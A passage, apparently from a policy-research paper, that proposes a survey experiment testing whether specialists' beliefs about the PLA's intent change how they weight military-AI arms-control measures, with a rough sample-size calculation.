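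A controlled experiment could separate intent from the other explanations better than a comparison of publications. Yoder and Haynes tested in the laboratory how trust develops between players, not whether a belief about the PLA changes a specialist's choice of measures. To test that, researchers could give every participant the same file on verification methods and Chinese capabilities, and vary only a paragraph on what the PLA wants. Each participant would then divide 100 points among chip controls, a hotline, a ban on attacking satellites and a cap on autonomous aircraft. If beliefs about intent affected only the weight given to each measure, most participants would give every measure some points, but the split would depend on which paragraph they had read.

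Suppose that in such an experiment, 60% of participants told that the PLA wants parity supported a cap, compared with 45% of those told that it wants dominance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 170 participants in each group, or 510 for all three readings. That may be more specialists in Chinese military AI than they could recruit. They would need fewer if each specialist judged several invented countries. Using invented countries would also stop participants from rejecting the paragraph on intent because of their existing views on China.
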